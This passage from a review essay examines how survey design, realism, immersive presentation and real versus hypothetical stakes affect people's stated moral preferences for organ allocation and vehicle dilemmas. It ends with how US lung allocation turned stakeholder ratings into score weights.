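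A respondent who wants a lottery may see a difference between the patients and still think both deserve a chance. Using waiting time to break the tie would deny one of them that chance. The algorithm would have to draw lots even when the scores differ, perhaps with better odds for the patient with the higher score. People would also have to trust the draw. *Screening with tolls and damages* (2025) describes concerns that officials might fake lotteries for affordable housing, and cites the Canadian town of Whistler, which used lotteries in the past but chose a waiting list partly because people saw it as fair.

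In *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024), Meyer, Kim and colleagues asked people what should happen when two equally accurate models give different answers about a case, such as whether to interview a job applicant. Participants most often wanted a human expert to decide, and random choice was the least popular of six options. This need not contradict the support for lotteries in Bodenschatz and colleagues' experiments, where everyone knew exactly what each option would do. When two models give different answers, people may think there is a right answer that an expert or more information could reveal.

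A coin-flip button records all three reasons in the same way, so a survey should offer them separately. In *Who Gets the Kidney?*, Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) gave language models suitable options, including that both patients deserve the kidney, that they are too similar, and that the respondent needs more information. The models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, seldom chose any of these. Researchers should therefore not use such models to estimate how often people would choose these options, but could include them in a survey of people. It would also help to ask a follow-up question in which one patient gains five extra years of life. A respondent who saw a tie should then choose that patient, while one who wants both to have a chance may still ask for the coin.

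## Whether fuller descriptions and immersive presentation change the answers

Researchers can also make a scenario more realistic without adding new options, by describing the case more fully, basing it on a real event, or showing it as an animation or in virtual reality. Most studies that compare these formats use dilemmas about cars and trolleys rather than kidney allocation. Participants' choices had no real consequences, so these studies test how description and presentation affect hypothetical answers.

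### Text, screens and headsets

In *How does the method change what we measure?*, Sütfeld, Ehinger and colleagues (2019) compared six ways of asking drivers whom they would spare in an unavoidable crash. In the first study, 85 people, mostly from a German university, each made 20 choices in a computer-generated street and 20 with words on a grey background instead. About half wore a virtual-reality headset and the rest used an ordinary monitor. In the second study, all 93 people wore headsets and had about four seconds for some choices and less than two for others.

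The broad pattern was the same in all six conditions. Participants saved children about 90% of the time, women about 60% and elderly people about 10%. Sütfeld and colleagues concluded that the methods "appear to measure very similar constructs". That seems right for the order in which people rank potential victims, but the evidence is weaker for the size of the weights.

Participants gave elderly people more weight when they saw a lifelike street instead of reading text. In the second study, being elderly had a weight of −6.9 on the log-odds scale, which was also used for the kidney weights. Showing the street raised the weight by 4.6 (95% credible interval 3.0 to 6.3), offsetting two-thirds of that penalty. The rise was smaller in the first study, at 1.8, and could have been due to chance. The overall percentages changed little because participants still usually saved the younger person.

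Sütfeld and colleagues suggest two explanations. The word "elderly" may make age stand out because it says nothing else about the person. Or the elderly figures may have looked younger than the researchers intended, since some participants said they needed longer to tell them from other adults. The preference for children did not weaken, though it should have if lifelike scenes made age matter less in general.

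Headsets had no clear effect compared with monitors, but the study could easily have missed one. For elderly people, the interval for this effect ran from −0.9 to 5.0, which includes effects as large as that of the lifelike street. The comparison also mixed the effect of the headset with that of a time limit, because people with headsets had about four seconds to answer and people at monitors had as long as they liked. The time limit probably mattered little, since people at monitors gave 72–82% of their answers within it.

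Much tighter limits, of 1.2 to 1.6 seconds per choice, did weaken people's preferences about age at both ends of the scale, as would happen if people made more mistakes. Sütfeld and colleagues could not tell whether participants misidentified the figures or had no time to finish thinking. Either way, such realistic time pressure does not help a designer who wants considered judgements.

### Drawings and animations

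A later study of self-driving cars did find differences. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 103 students black-and-white drawings of traffic scenes and another 101 students three-dimensional animations of the same scenes. Both groups also read a short description. For each scene, the students rated from 1 to 5 the relevance of ten considerations, including physical harm, legality, delay and damage to the car.

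In scenes with little danger, students who saw animations rated damage to the car as less relevant than students who saw drawings did (about 3.1 versus 3.8), and physical harm as slightly more relevant (3.8 versus 3.6). In dangerous scenes, they put more weight on whether a pedestrian was responsible for the danger (3.6 versus 3.1). Gros and colleagues interpret this as a shift towards minimising harm. However, students who saw animations also rated social status as more relevant, which doesn't obviously fit that interpretation. In dangerous scenes, they also rated damage to the car as slightly more relevant, but this difference was not significant.

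The animations may have changed what students believed about the scenes rather than what they valued. For scenes designed to be safe, 60% of answers from the drawing group classified the scene as safe, compared with 50% from the animation group. Somebody who thinks a pedestrian is in danger will consider physical harm more relevant. The researchers ran the two studies about a year apart and did not assign students to formats at random, so the groups may have differed to begin with.

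The list of attributes was identical in both studies, but 65 of the 101 students who saw animations considered it complete, compared with 52 of the 103 who saw drawings. Eight people in each group suggested relevant additions. The more polished animations seem to have made students more satisfied with the list without helping them to improve it, which is a concern for anyone who uses animation to find missing attributes.

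These results need not contradict those of Sütfeld and colleagues. A difference of 0.2 points in how relevant people consider physical harm may be too small to change which pedestrian they would save. The two studies also compared formats differently. Sütfeld's participants saw both the street and the text version and may have tried to answer consistently, whereas each student in the later study saw only one format.

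### Why virtual reality produces more sacrifices

The largest effects of presentation come from trolley and footbridge dilemmas. Psychologists call sacrificing one person to save several a "utilitarian" choice, whatever the reason. *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, found that such choices were generally more common in virtual reality than on paper. The table gives five of the review's comparisons.

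| Dilemma | Participants | Sacrificed one person in virtual reality | Favoured the sacrifice on paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trolley | 40 | 95% | 76% |
| Trolley, five variants | 60 | 82% | 77% |
| Footbridge | 62 | 63% | 10% |
| Footbridge | 82 | 53% | 18% |
| Footbridge | 107 | 43% | 31% |

In *Virtual Morality*, a 2016 study by Francis, Howard and colleagues, 63% of participants favoured the sacrifice in virtual reality and 10% did without it, so the odds were about 15 times higher in virtual reality. The gap in the study with 107 participants is small and could easily be due to chance. All five comparisons point in the same direction, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

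One possible reason, which Carron and colleagues mention in their survey of earlier work, is that people treat virtual reality as a game. If that were the main reason, frequent players would probably choose differently, but weekly hours of gaming had virtually no influence on choices in Sütfeld and colleagues' crash scenes. In some of the virtual footbridge studies, participants' hearts also beat faster than on paper, which doesn't suggest indifference, although games can raise heart rates too.

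Another is the difference between judging an act and performing it. Francis and colleagues partly tested this by also asking their readers whether they *would* push the man, and again only 10% said yes. The wording of the question therefore can't explain the gap in that study, although people may be bad at predicting what they would do. The physical movement doesn't seem to explain it either. In the study with 82 participants, 53% sacrificed the man when they had to push him and 55% when they only had to make a gesture.

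Virtual reality may also direct people's attention to the victims. In *Physical presence during moral action in immersive virtual reality*, the study with 107 participants, Terbeck and colleagues asked people to explain their decisions. People more often mentioned the people involved after experiencing the dilemma, whereas after reading it they more often mentioned abstract principles and consequences for themselves, such as breaking the law. But attention to the victims doesn't clearly favour sacrificing the man on the footbridge, because he is also in view and is much closer than the five workers.

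The contrast with Sütfeld and colleagues' results probably has more to do with the task than with the headset. In every format, their participants chose which of two victims to spare, and did not have to decide whether a moral rule against killing should give way to a better outcome. A choice between two kidney patients is more like the crash task in both respects, so a headset would probably affect responses to it less than responses to the footbridge dilemma. This is an inference, since none of these studies involved kidneys.

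### Historical events and Covid-19

Researchers can instead keep the written format and replace the invented story with a real event. For *Deontology and Utilitarianism in Real Life*, Körner and Deutsch (2022) wrote 38 dilemmas based on historical events. In one, the reader heads the French agency for biomedicine in 2007 and must decide whether to introduce a new definition of death for organ donors. The new definition would provide many more usable organs, but in rare cases doctors would stop trying to revive someone they might have saved.

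The researchers compared historical cases with trolley-type dilemmas in samples of 545 German speakers, mostly students, and 244 people in the United States. On a seven-point scale, the German speakers rated the historical cases as more typical of real life (5.0, compared with 3.9) and less absurd (3.2, compared with 4.7). They also spent 10% longer on each word. The US participants saw smaller differences in realism but found the historical cases easier to take seriously (5.5, compared with 5.0).

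People's moral judgements did not differ significantly overall between the types of dilemma in either sample. This isn't strong evidence that realism makes no difference, because the historical cases had different subjects from the other dilemmas. A dilemma about organ donation and one about a runaway trolley could get the same average approval for unrelated reasons.

A fairer test keeps the moral conflict the same. In early 2021, Carron and colleagues gave 140 participants a scenario in which a hospital can save five patients only by taking a treatment away from one, who will die. Half read about a shortage of oxygen caused by a new coronavirus, and half about a shortage of antibiotics after bacteria contaminated a city's water. Participants rated the coronavirus version about a point higher on a six-point scale for plausibility, factuality and resemblance to people's experience, but their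 moral answers did not differ significantly. A second experiment with 320 students had the same result.

The second experiment also varied how certain the outcome was. Some versions guaranteed that the treatment would save all five patients and ruled out alternatives such as moving them to another hospital. These assurances made participants more willing to take the treatment away but did not change how appropriate participants thought taking it away was. The test of realism was fairly mild, though. Both the more and the less realistic versions took place in a hospital with too few supplies, and even the less realistic one scored at least 4.4 out of 6 on all three measures.

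Carron, Brigaud and colleagues (2024), in *Being blind (or not) to scenarios used in sacrificial dilemmas*, went further and removed the story altogether. Half of 334 students read three classic dilemmas, including the footbridge case, in full. The others read only the questions, which condensed each dilemma into one sentence. The story did not affect judgements about whether the sacrifice was appropriate, but it raised willingness to carry it out by half a point on a six-point scale. About a sixth of that increase was attributable to the story making the sacrifice seem more likely to work. Surprisingly, the story did not make the dilemmas seem more realistic.

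In these experiments, extra context changed what people expected to happen and what they said they would do, but not what they thought was right. This is mildly reassuring for a designer who asks who *should* get a kidney, but only if the added details don't change the moral question. Carron and colleagues also describe research by Watkins and Laham in which people found it more acceptable to kill one person to save five in a war than in peacetime. Setting a story in a war makes it more specific, but also changes which rules people think apply.

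### When the answer depends on earlier allocations

However lifelike a single case is, it usually leaves out who has already received something. A respondent may want to give priority to parents until enough of them have had treatment, and then to somebody else. Chen, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Local Justice and Machine Learning*, built a model for preferences like this. They asked people to distribute a limited supply of a cure in an imaginary epidemic. The value that a person places on the state of the epidemic is

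$$R=\sum_i w_i\min\{x_i,c_i\},$$

where $x_i$ is the share of group $i$ that has received the cure, $w_i$ is the group's weight, and $c_i$ is the share at which the person thinks the group has had enough. Up to that threshold, every further dose adds value in proportion to the weight. Beyond it, further doses add nothing.

Suppose a respondent gives caregivers a weight of 3 and a threshold of 50%, and elderly people a weight of 2 and a threshold of 80%. Nobody belongs to both groups, and each monthly delivery can supply 40% of either group.

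- In the first round, treating caregivers adds 3 × 0.4 = 1.2, and treating elderly people adds 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. She chooses the caregivers.
- In the second round, 40% of caregivers have already had the cure, so only another 10% count before they reach the threshold. Treating more caregivers adds 3 × 0.1 = 0.3, while treating elderly people still adds 0.8. She chooses the elderly.

If the first delivery had gone to elderly people instead, she would choose caregivers in the second round, by 1.2 to 0.8, with the same values. Survey answers about only the first round would suggest that caregivers should always come first, and an algorithm with fixed weights based on those answers would send them the second delivery as well. If the survey covered the second round without describing the first, respondents might assume different histories, and the designer would mistake their different assumptions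 for different values.

Chen and colleagues tried the model on 33 people, who each answered 20 questions. Each question compared two ways of distributing the cure over three phases and showed how many people in six overlapping groups would be cured, die or remain at risk. The researchers simulated 10,000 adults using American census, health and employment data to make these figures realistic. On average, participants prioritized caregivers at first, and later elderly people and those who had followed public-health advice.

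The sample was too small to establish these shifts statistically. With positive weights, the formula guarantees that each group's average value rises more slowly as more of its members receive the cure. The researchers note that this shape fits the intuition of diminishing benefits, but it isn't evidence that people think this way. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. One participant justified a choice by noting that many elderly and medically vulnerable people had already received the cure.

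### Everyday traffic instead of crashes

In vehicle ethics, some researchers want to change what the scenarios are about, not only how they are presented. In 2023, Cecchini, Brantley and Dubljević proposed replacing trolley-type crashes with simulations of realistic traffic, to learn more about how people make moral decisions when they drive. One argument for this comes from a theory that Dubljević developed with Eric Racine, which Carron and colleagues summarise. It holds that moral judgments depend on the character and intentions of the person acting, the act itself and its consequences. A typical crash dilemma gives plenty of information about the consequences but almost none about the person.

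*Goodness behind a wheel*, the later study by Cecchini and other colleagues, did not ask how a car should distribute risk. The study by Gros and colleagues comes closer to that question, because half of its scenes were not emergencies. In one, an empty self-driving car on a narrow street has to decide how much room to leave a pedestrian in a wheelchair on one pavement and another pedestrian on the opposite side. Students who saw drawings rated the relevance of damage to the car at an average of 3.8 in the safe scene designed to test it and 2.0 in the dangerous one. This 1.8-point gap is more than twice the largest difference between drawings and animations. The choice of situation can therefore matter much more than how realistic it looks, and weights derived from crash scenarios may be badly wrong for ordinary driving.

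### The price of extra detail

Added detail makes it harder to know what respondents are judging. The animations differed from the drawings in movement, colour, depth, background and camera angle, and Gros and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell which of these mattered. Text that describes a pedestrian as elderly gives everyone the same fact, but one respondent may see a grey-haired figure on a screen as a frail 80-year-old and another as a healthy 60-year-old. The researcher will record both as judging the same case.

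Realistic uncertainty causes a similar problem. In Körner and Deutsch's example, an operation on conjoined twins will save one baby and kill the other, and both will die without it. If the outcomes were uncertain, a respondent could refuse the operation hoping that both would live. That answer would reflect optimism as much as a belief that doctors should not kill one child to save another. Allocation surveys that keep the uncertainty doctors face can at least state the probabilities and ask respondents what they believed about them.

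Results also become harder to compare, because two research teams can use the same list of patient attributes but are unlikely to build the same virtual hospital. Headsets and simulated streets are expensive, which is one reason most of the virtual-reality studies had only a few dozen to a couple of hundred participants, while the Moral Machine reached millions with simple drawings. In the kidney studies, extra facts that added to the conflict between patients also made answers less consistent.

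*The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) orders ways of simulating future technology from written descriptions to full physical simulations, and leaves open when the laborious ones are worth the effort. Domurat, writing about virtual reality in decision research, suggests that immersion is worthwhile if a person's viewpoint, the emotions of the situation or the presence of other people is part of the decision under study, and that a standard task is enough otherwise. By this test, a headset could help researchers study how a doctor chooses between two patients in a crowded emergency room. A written question already resembles the task of a committee that sets the weights for a transplant algorithm, because the committee works from written figures in a meeting.

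## Hypothetical choices compared with choices that have real consequences

A committee that sets the weights for a transplant algorithm knows that patients' lives depend on those weights, while survey participants know that their answers will affect no one. If this shifts participants' answers in a consistent direction, for instance by making them sound more generous than they would be if the choice were real, the survey has a hypothetical bias. Such a bias does not average out as random noise does.

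To detect a bias, a researcher needs two versions of the same choice, one hypothetical and one with real consequences. Ethical and legal concerns make this nearly impossible with human kidneys. In *Eliciting Preferences over Life and Death*, Sullivan (2020) therefore studied choices about cats instead.

### A transplant for one of two cats

Kidney disease kills many cats, and vets generally can't keep them alive on dialysis. Vets can transplant a kidney from a shelter cat, and the recipient's owner then adopts the donor. Donors are plentiful, but the surgery typically costs $12,000 to $18,000. Sullivan offered $12,000 towards one transplant and planned to find two cats that were unlikely to get a transplant without financial help. Whoever directed the money would therefore probably decide which cat lived.

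In October 2020, 311 Americans on Mechanical Turk answered four hypothetical questions about cats and the same four about human patients. They then learned from a consent form that their remaining decisions might direct a real transplant, and answered the cat questions again. Sullivan would pick one participant at random and fund the transplant for whichever cat best fitted that person's answers. Letting all 311 vote instead could have given people a reason to answer tactically. The choice of cat had no effect on anyone's pay.

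The questions described patients only by how long they would live with and without a transplant. Sullivan asked participants to assume that these figures were certain, that all patients were adults with a good quality of life, and that nobody would get a second chance. The information about patients was therefore very stylized, although the choices had realistic consequences.

Sullivan planned the operation for spring 2021, but it is unclear whether it took place. *Kidney transplants for cats* (2024), a blog post, repeats a remark about a cat "actually getting" a transplant in the experiment, but the remark dates from November 2020, before the planned date. Sullivan's CV, from August 2024 or later, lists the study with the same abstract and no journal, so there may be no newer version. Participants had reason to expect the operation when they answered, which matters more for the results than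 whether it took place.

### What a switching point reveals

In one question, patient A would live 6 months without a transplant and 24 months with one. Patient B would live 9 months without a transplant. Participants saw a table in which B's survival with a transplant rose by a month in each row, from 24 months to 48, and marked the row where they would switch from treating A to treating B.

People with different principles would switch at different points:

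- Someone who wants the kidney to last as long as possible switches once B would live more than 24 months.
- Someone who wants to add the most life switches once B would live more than 27 months, because A gains 18 months and B starts from 9.
- Someone who always helps the patient who would die first never switches, because A has less time left.

Suppose a participant switches at 36 months. Treating A gives A 24 months and B 9, for a total of 33. Treating B gives A 6 months and B 36, for a total of 42. She is therefore willing to give up nine months of total survival to avoid leaving A with six.

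Sullivan summarised these trade-offs with a standard formula from economics. If the patients live $x_A$ and $x_B$ months, the value of the outcome is

$$u(x_A,x_B)=\left(x_A^{\rho}+x_B^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}.$$

When $\rho$ is 1, only the total survival time matters. As $\rho$ falls, equality matters more, until only the shorter life counts. In this question, a $\rho$ of zero corresponds to switching at 36 months, because the formula then compares the products of the two survival times, and 24 × 9 equals 6 × 36. People who switch earlier have a positive $\rho$ and mainly seek efficiency, while those who switch later have a negative $\rho$ and mainly seek equality. Sullivan averaged each person's $\rho$ over the four questions.

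The method is efficient because a single switching point contains as much information as 25 separate pairwise comparisons, but participants had to treat one patient in every row. To give them more freedom, Sullivan also asked them to rank five rules, first hypothetically and then for real. The rules were to add the most life, use the kidney for the longest time, treat the patient who would die first, give both an equal chance, or treat nobody. In the real ranking, 40% put adding the most life first and 36% put using the kidney for the longest time first. Most people ranked the equal chance fourth, just above treating nobody. In the experiment by Bodenschatz and colleagues, by contrast, nearly half of deciders chose a lottery when other people's earnings were at stake.

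### What changed when the choice became real

In the questions about real patients, about 80% of participants switched to treating the longer-lived cat once it stood to gain enough. About 4% always treated the cat that would die first.

Sullivan's abstract states that 46% of participants allocated a hypothetical transplant differently from a real one. This figure is the share who ranked the five rules in a different order when the choice was real; 25% changed their first choice. On the four patient questions, 83.3% changed at least one answer. For 25.7%, the changes reversed the sign of $\rho$, which moved them between the efficiency and equality groups.

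The group hardly changed. Similar numbers of people moved in each direction, and the average $\rho$ was −0.32 for hypothetical choices and −0.29 for real ones (p = 0.50). The share of people who preferred each rule also stayed nearly the same. Sullivan concludes that hypothetical answers may be reliable for the group but noisy for individuals.

### Whether the hypothetical answers were noisier

Some of these changes would probably have happened anyway. If each of four answers independently had a 14% chance of changing, the rate that Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong found for repeated dilemmas, the share of people who changed at least one would be

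$$1-(1-0.14)^4=0.45.$$

At 20%, which is roughly how often two answers to a contested kidney question disagree, the share would be 59%.

Both figures are below Sullivan's 83.3%, but the comparison is rough. A choice between two options can change in only one way, whereas Sullivan's tables had 20 to 31 rows, and moving the switching point by a single month counted as a change. On the other hand, participants gave both sets of answers within half an hour and may have remembered the first set. Ordinary inconsistency could explain much of the 83.3%, but we can't tell how much from these numbers.

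Small changes could also have moved people between the efficiency and equality groups. In the question with the shortest survival times, A would live one month without a transplant and two with it, and B would live two months without one. Somebody who switches at three months has a $\rho$ of 1, and somebody who switches at five has a $\rho$ of about −0.35. Switching at five months instead of three lowers a person's average over the four questions by about a third of a point, enough to reclassify somebody whose average was slightly positive.

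The order of the questions is another problem. Everyone answered the hypothetical questions first, because Sullivan expected people to repeat their real choices if those came first. By the time a cat's life was at stake, participants had already completed eight similar tables, which may have made them more careful through practice or less careful through boredom. A control group that answered the hypothetical questions twice would have shown how much answers change with repetition alone. Without one, it is impossible to tell from the changes alone whether the first answers were noisier than the second.

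Sullivan has some separate evidence that the real answers were more informative. In a later task, participants decided which of two future participants should get a larger payment. The $\rho$ from their real cat choices helped predict the $\rho$ from these payment decisions, while the $\rho$ from their hypothetical cat choices did not significantly improve the prediction. But the two coefficients were 0.23 and 0.14, each with a standard error of about 0.09, so it is unclear whether they really differ. The payment decisions also had real consequences and came after the real cat choices, so a person's state of mind may have been more similar in those two tasks.

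### How far the result applies to human patients

The evidence against a large bias is stronger. If the p-value of 0.50 comes from an ordinary comparison of means, the data are compatible with a difference in average $\rho$ of up to about 0.12. In the example with patients A and B, a difference of 0.12 would move a switching point near 36 months by about two months. The averages include only the 244 people whose choices fitted the formula in both conditions, but the rankings cover everyone and also show no overall shift.

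However, each participant had only a 1 in 311 chance of directing the money, so the stakes were smaller than they might appear. Participants also didn't know exactly how Sullivan would match their answers to two actual cats. If many people ignored such a remote possibility, their real and hypothetical answers would be similar for that reason. Cat owners, who made up 38% of the sample and had more reason to care, answered much like everyone else. This is mildly reassuring, although it could also mean that neither group took the possibility seriously.

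The bigger difference between this experiment and a kidney survey is in the attributes that participants compared. Participants weighed one survival time against another, and neither answer would embarrass anybody. Surveys about human patients also ask about drinking, dependents and criminal records. A respondent may want to appear forgiving towards a former drinker when nothing is at stake, but be less forgiving when there is a real kidney to allocate. Sullivan's experiment could not detect this bias. The participants also answered hypothetical questions about humans, but nobody can check those answers against real choices.

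Sullivan hoped that small payments might replace expensive transplants in future experiments, but they seem to be a poor substitute when the aim is to learn one person's priorities. Payment choices explained only about 12% of the variation in transplant choices, and 28% of people favoured equality in one task and efficiency in the other. Sullivan reports that 84% of those who favoured equality between cats also favoured equality in payments, but 71% of all participants did too.

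### When the decider can profit

*What we say and what we do* (FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues, 2012) reports the best-known evidence that people behave differently when a moral choice is real. The experimenters gave 20 participants £20 each and 20 chances to protect a stranger from electric shocks. Paying £1 cancelled a shock, paying less made it milder, and paying nothing left it at full strength. At the end, the money participants kept could be multiplied by a random number of up to ten.

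Participants who faced the real choice kept £12.52 on average, and all of them kept something. Another 26 people, who only read a short description of the experiment, said they would keep an average of £1.53. The researchers also asked 88 others to compare the two situations, and 74% wrongly expected participants to inflict less harm when the choice was real.

The stranger was working with the researchers, and the shocks had been recorded earlier. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people who seriously doubted the set-up. The 15 who believed it most firmly still kept £11.75 on average, so disbelief probably doesn't explain the result.

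The answer options may explain some of the difference between the hypothetical and real choices, though. The short description asked people whether they would spend their £20 to stop all the shocks or keep the money. The average of £1.53 kept and the standard deviation of £5.43 are almost exactly what would result if two of the 26 people kept everything and the other 24 kept nothing. Participants in the real experiment could also pay for milder shocks and keep the rest, an option that might have appealed to many of the 24 if the description had included it.

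FeldmanHall and colleagues then tried three fuller hypothetical versions. Participants read a longer text in the first, worked through all 20 decisions on a computer in the second, and also met the stranger and felt a sample shock in the third. People kept more imaginary money with each step. In the third version, the amount did not differ significantly from that in the real experiment, although with only 15 people a moderate difference could have gone undetected. This suggests that a vivid situation can change what people say they would do even when nothing is at stake. In the French experiments by Carron and colleagues, a written story similarly changed people's willingness to act, but not their judgement of what was appropriate.

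For allocation, the main limitation is that participants could profit from another person's pain, whereas somebody who sets priorities for kidneys usually has nothing to gain. If a committee member did stand to gain, perhaps because a relative was on the waiting list, the designer would want to know which patient the member thought should come first, not which one they would choose when tempted. A hypothetical question may measure this better because it removes the temptation.

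### When only other people can lose

In several experiments, choices had real consequences but did not affect the participants' own money. In *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018), participants could press a button to redirect a shock from a cage of five mice to a cage of one. When the choice seemed real, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of those who only imagined it said they would.

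Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, point out that their own experiment found the opposite. Participants could click a switch so that one child in a Ugandan orphanage would lose a meal instead of five others. Fewer people did this than said they would.

| Experiment | Decision | Could the decider gain? | Hypothetical | Real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
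| FeldmanHall and colleagues | Keep money while a stranger gets shocks | Yes | £1.53 of £20 | £12.52 of £20 |
| *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* | Shock one mouse to spare five | No | 66% | 84% |
| Colman and colleagues, British participants | Take one child's meal to save five | No | 91% | 80% |
| Colman and colleagues, Chinese participants | Take one child's meal to save five | No | 73% | 49% |
| Sullivan | Choose which cat gets a transplant (average $\rho$) | No | −0.32 | −0.29 |

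The largest gap is in the experiment where the decider could profit, so temptation may well explain much of it. But temptation can't explain the differences of 11 to 24 percentage points in the experiments with mice and meals. A designer also couldn't correct for these differences with a standard adjustment, because they go in opposite directions. Colman and colleagues mention a possible cause: people who are calm find it hard to foresee how they will feel when they face the choice. That could make them more willing to act in one situation and less willing in another.

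In both of these experiments, five victims would be harmed unless participants intervened to redirect the harm to someone else. Sullivan's participants had no such default. They had to choose a recipient, and neither choice meant harming a cat that would otherwise have been safe. The typical kidney question is similar in this respect. If real consequences mostly affect people's readiness to intervene, this could explain why the average was so stable in the transplant experiment. This is only a conjecture, since the experiments also differed in their victims, stakes and participants.

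Colman and colleagues also object to the deception in the mouse experiment, in which no mouse received a shock. Participants, especially those who had heard of Milgram's obedience experiments, may have suspected that the shocks were not real, and that suspicion would have made the "real" choice partly hypothetical too.

### Judgements about real decisions

Most of these hypothetical questions asked people what they would do, but a designer usually wants to know what they think somebody *should* do. *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real* (Gold, Pulford and Colman, 2014) compared judgements about what somebody should do. In an online survey of 1,215 people, some participants read about a game show in which five contestants are about to lose their prize money. Peter can press a button so that a different contestant loses instead. Peter is either a member of the audience or another contestant,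 and his own winnings are safe. More people thought Peter should press the button when he was in the audience than when he was a contestant.

The researchers then ran a real quiz with £10 prizes for 202 people at a British university. Some participants decided whether to press the button, and others, the observers, judged what the decider should do. This time, 67% of the observers thought a contestant should press it, while 47% thought an audience member should.

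The evidence for this reversal is suggestive but weak. In the hypothetical version with £10 prizes, the difference between contestants and audience members narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.066). In the real quiz it was barely significant (p = 0.046), and only 91 observers gave an answer that favoured one side. The two studies also had different participants.

In the quiz, 77–79% of deciders pressed the button, although only about 57% of observers thought they should. So people's actions may not match what most people judge to be right, even when they have nothing to gain. Observers' own positions also affected their judgements. Among audience members judging a contestant, 78% wanted the button pressed, compared with only 36% of contestants judging an audience member. Gold and colleagues suggest that contestants found it easier to imagine being the one who lost. By the same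 reasoning, patients on a waiting list might judge a transplant rule differently from members of the public, and the difference might be larger once the rule applied to them.

### Predicting one person's choices

A group answering hypothetical questions and a group making real choices can have the same average even if nobody's hypothetical answers match their own real choices. If a tool learns one doctor's values from hypothetical answers, those answers need to match that doctor's real choices.

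In the mouse experiment, people's answers to standard trolley-type dilemmas did not predict whether they pressed the button. Among those who pressed it, people who had favoured sacrificing one person to save several did so faster and expressed less doubt, according to the British Psychological Society's *Psychology's favourite moral thought experiment doesn't predict real-world behaviour*. This was a hard test of whether the answers predict behaviour, because the earlier dilemmas concerned people rather than mice and 84% of participants pressed the button, leaving little variation to predict.

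A larger study found a clearer link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025), Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues gave 794 participants a choice between letting two people receive real, painful electric shocks and shocking a third person instead. Participants' answers to traditional hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did.

Each participant faced this choice twice, and about a third decided differently the second time, most of them to spread the pain more evenly. A researcher who saw only the choices might have mistaken these changes for noise, but people were following a consistent principle that took the first round into account. Participants also explained their choices by saying that they wanted to avoid responsibility, or that they believed it is better to suffer together than alone. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* criticises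 psychologists for calling the sacrifice "utilitarian" and the refusal "deontological", because using these labels presupposes a disputed theory of moral judgement.

Hypothetical answers can help predict choices with real consequences years later. Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, recruited 301 people who had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. This time, they decided which strangers would lose a $1 bonus. In each of 15 cases, each of two tracks had between zero and five bonuses on it, and participants could leave the trolley on its course or divert it. Their own bonuses were not at risk.

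People who had always minimised deaths in the earlier survey were 13 percentage points more likely than others to always minimise losses when bonuses were at stake. But some of these cases were easy because diverting the trolley destroyed nothing. In cases with at least one bonus on each track, where somebody had to lose, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. Dickinson's results support using hypothetical answers to forecast broad tendencies in a group, but they are far too weak to justify an algorithm that acts for a particular person based on a few such answers.

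### A policy that relied on hypothetical choices

Research on hypothetical choices inspired some American jurisdictions to change the organ donor question on their registration forms. In one such study from the early 2000s, recounted in The Faculty Lounge's *Kessler and Roth on organ donor registration* (2025), Johnson and Goldstein asked people whether they would register as donors. When people had to opt in, 42% were willing, compared with 79% when they had to answer yes or no.

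In *Increasing Organ Donor Registration as a Means to Increase Transplantation*, Kessler and Roth (2025) let people change their actual donor status and also examined registration data from US states. They found that asking a yes-or-no question was no more effective than having people opt in.

Registering as a donor is a decision about one's own body, so this result does not contradict Sullivan's finding about allocation between others. But it shows that hypothetical choices can misstate the average real choice by enough to mislead policymakers. Researchers could discover the error here by counting registrations. A transplant committee that adopts weights from a survey cannot check them this way, because nobody records which patient the public would have chosen if the choice had been real.

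## From stated values to a working score: organ allocation in the United States

Since 2023, American transplant officials have ranked candidates for lung transplants using a formula with weights based partly on stated values. They had asked doctors, patients and others how much different considerations should count, and the formula's weights broadly match the answers. Transplant records show how often staff follow the ranking.

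The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules, and a federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. For each donor, a computer ranks the possible recipients, and the regional procurement organisation that recovers the organs must offer them in that order. The earlier lung rules sorted candidates into classes with hard boundaries, such as a circle around the donor's hospital. The composite allocation score replaces these classes with a single number.

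### Turning ratings into weights

OPTN used the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty published in 1980, to find out what the weights should be. Participants compare two attributes at a time, pick the one that should count more, and rate the difference in importance from 1 (equal) to 9 (extreme). Academic kidney surveys usually infer weights from choices between patients instead.

Suppose a participant rates urgency 3 against survival after the transplant, survival 3 against nearness to the donor, and urgency 5 against nearness. The method treats each rating as a ratio, so 3 means "three times as important" and the reverse comparison gets 1/3.

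| | Urgency | Survival | Nearness | Geometric mean | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1 | 3 | 5 | 2.47 | 64% |
| Survival | 1/3 | 1 | 3 | 1.00 | 26% |
| Nearness | 1/5 | 1/3 | 1 | 0.41 | 10% |

The geometric mean of a row is the cube root of its three ratings multiplied together. For urgency, that is the cube root of 1 × 3 × 5, or 2.47. Dividing each mean by the sum of all three gives the weights. (Saaty's own method uses the principal eigenvector of the table, which gives the same answer when there are only three attributes.)

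Her ratings are slightly inconsistent. She rated urgency three times as important as survival, and survival three times as important as nearness. Those ratings imply that urgency is nine times as important as nearness, but she rated it five times as important. The weights calculated from her ratings make urgency about six times as important as nearness.

Treating ratings as ratios is a strong assumption. *Continuous Distribution of Lungs* (Alcorn 2020) labels a rating of 3 "moderate", but someone who moderately prefers urgency to another factor may not want it to count three times as much. A bigger problem is that "urgency matters more than nearness" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how urgent and how near. Having only a week to live surely matters more than a slightly shorter flight, but being slightly sicker may not justify flying an organ across the continent.

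### From the 2020 lung ratings to the 2023 score

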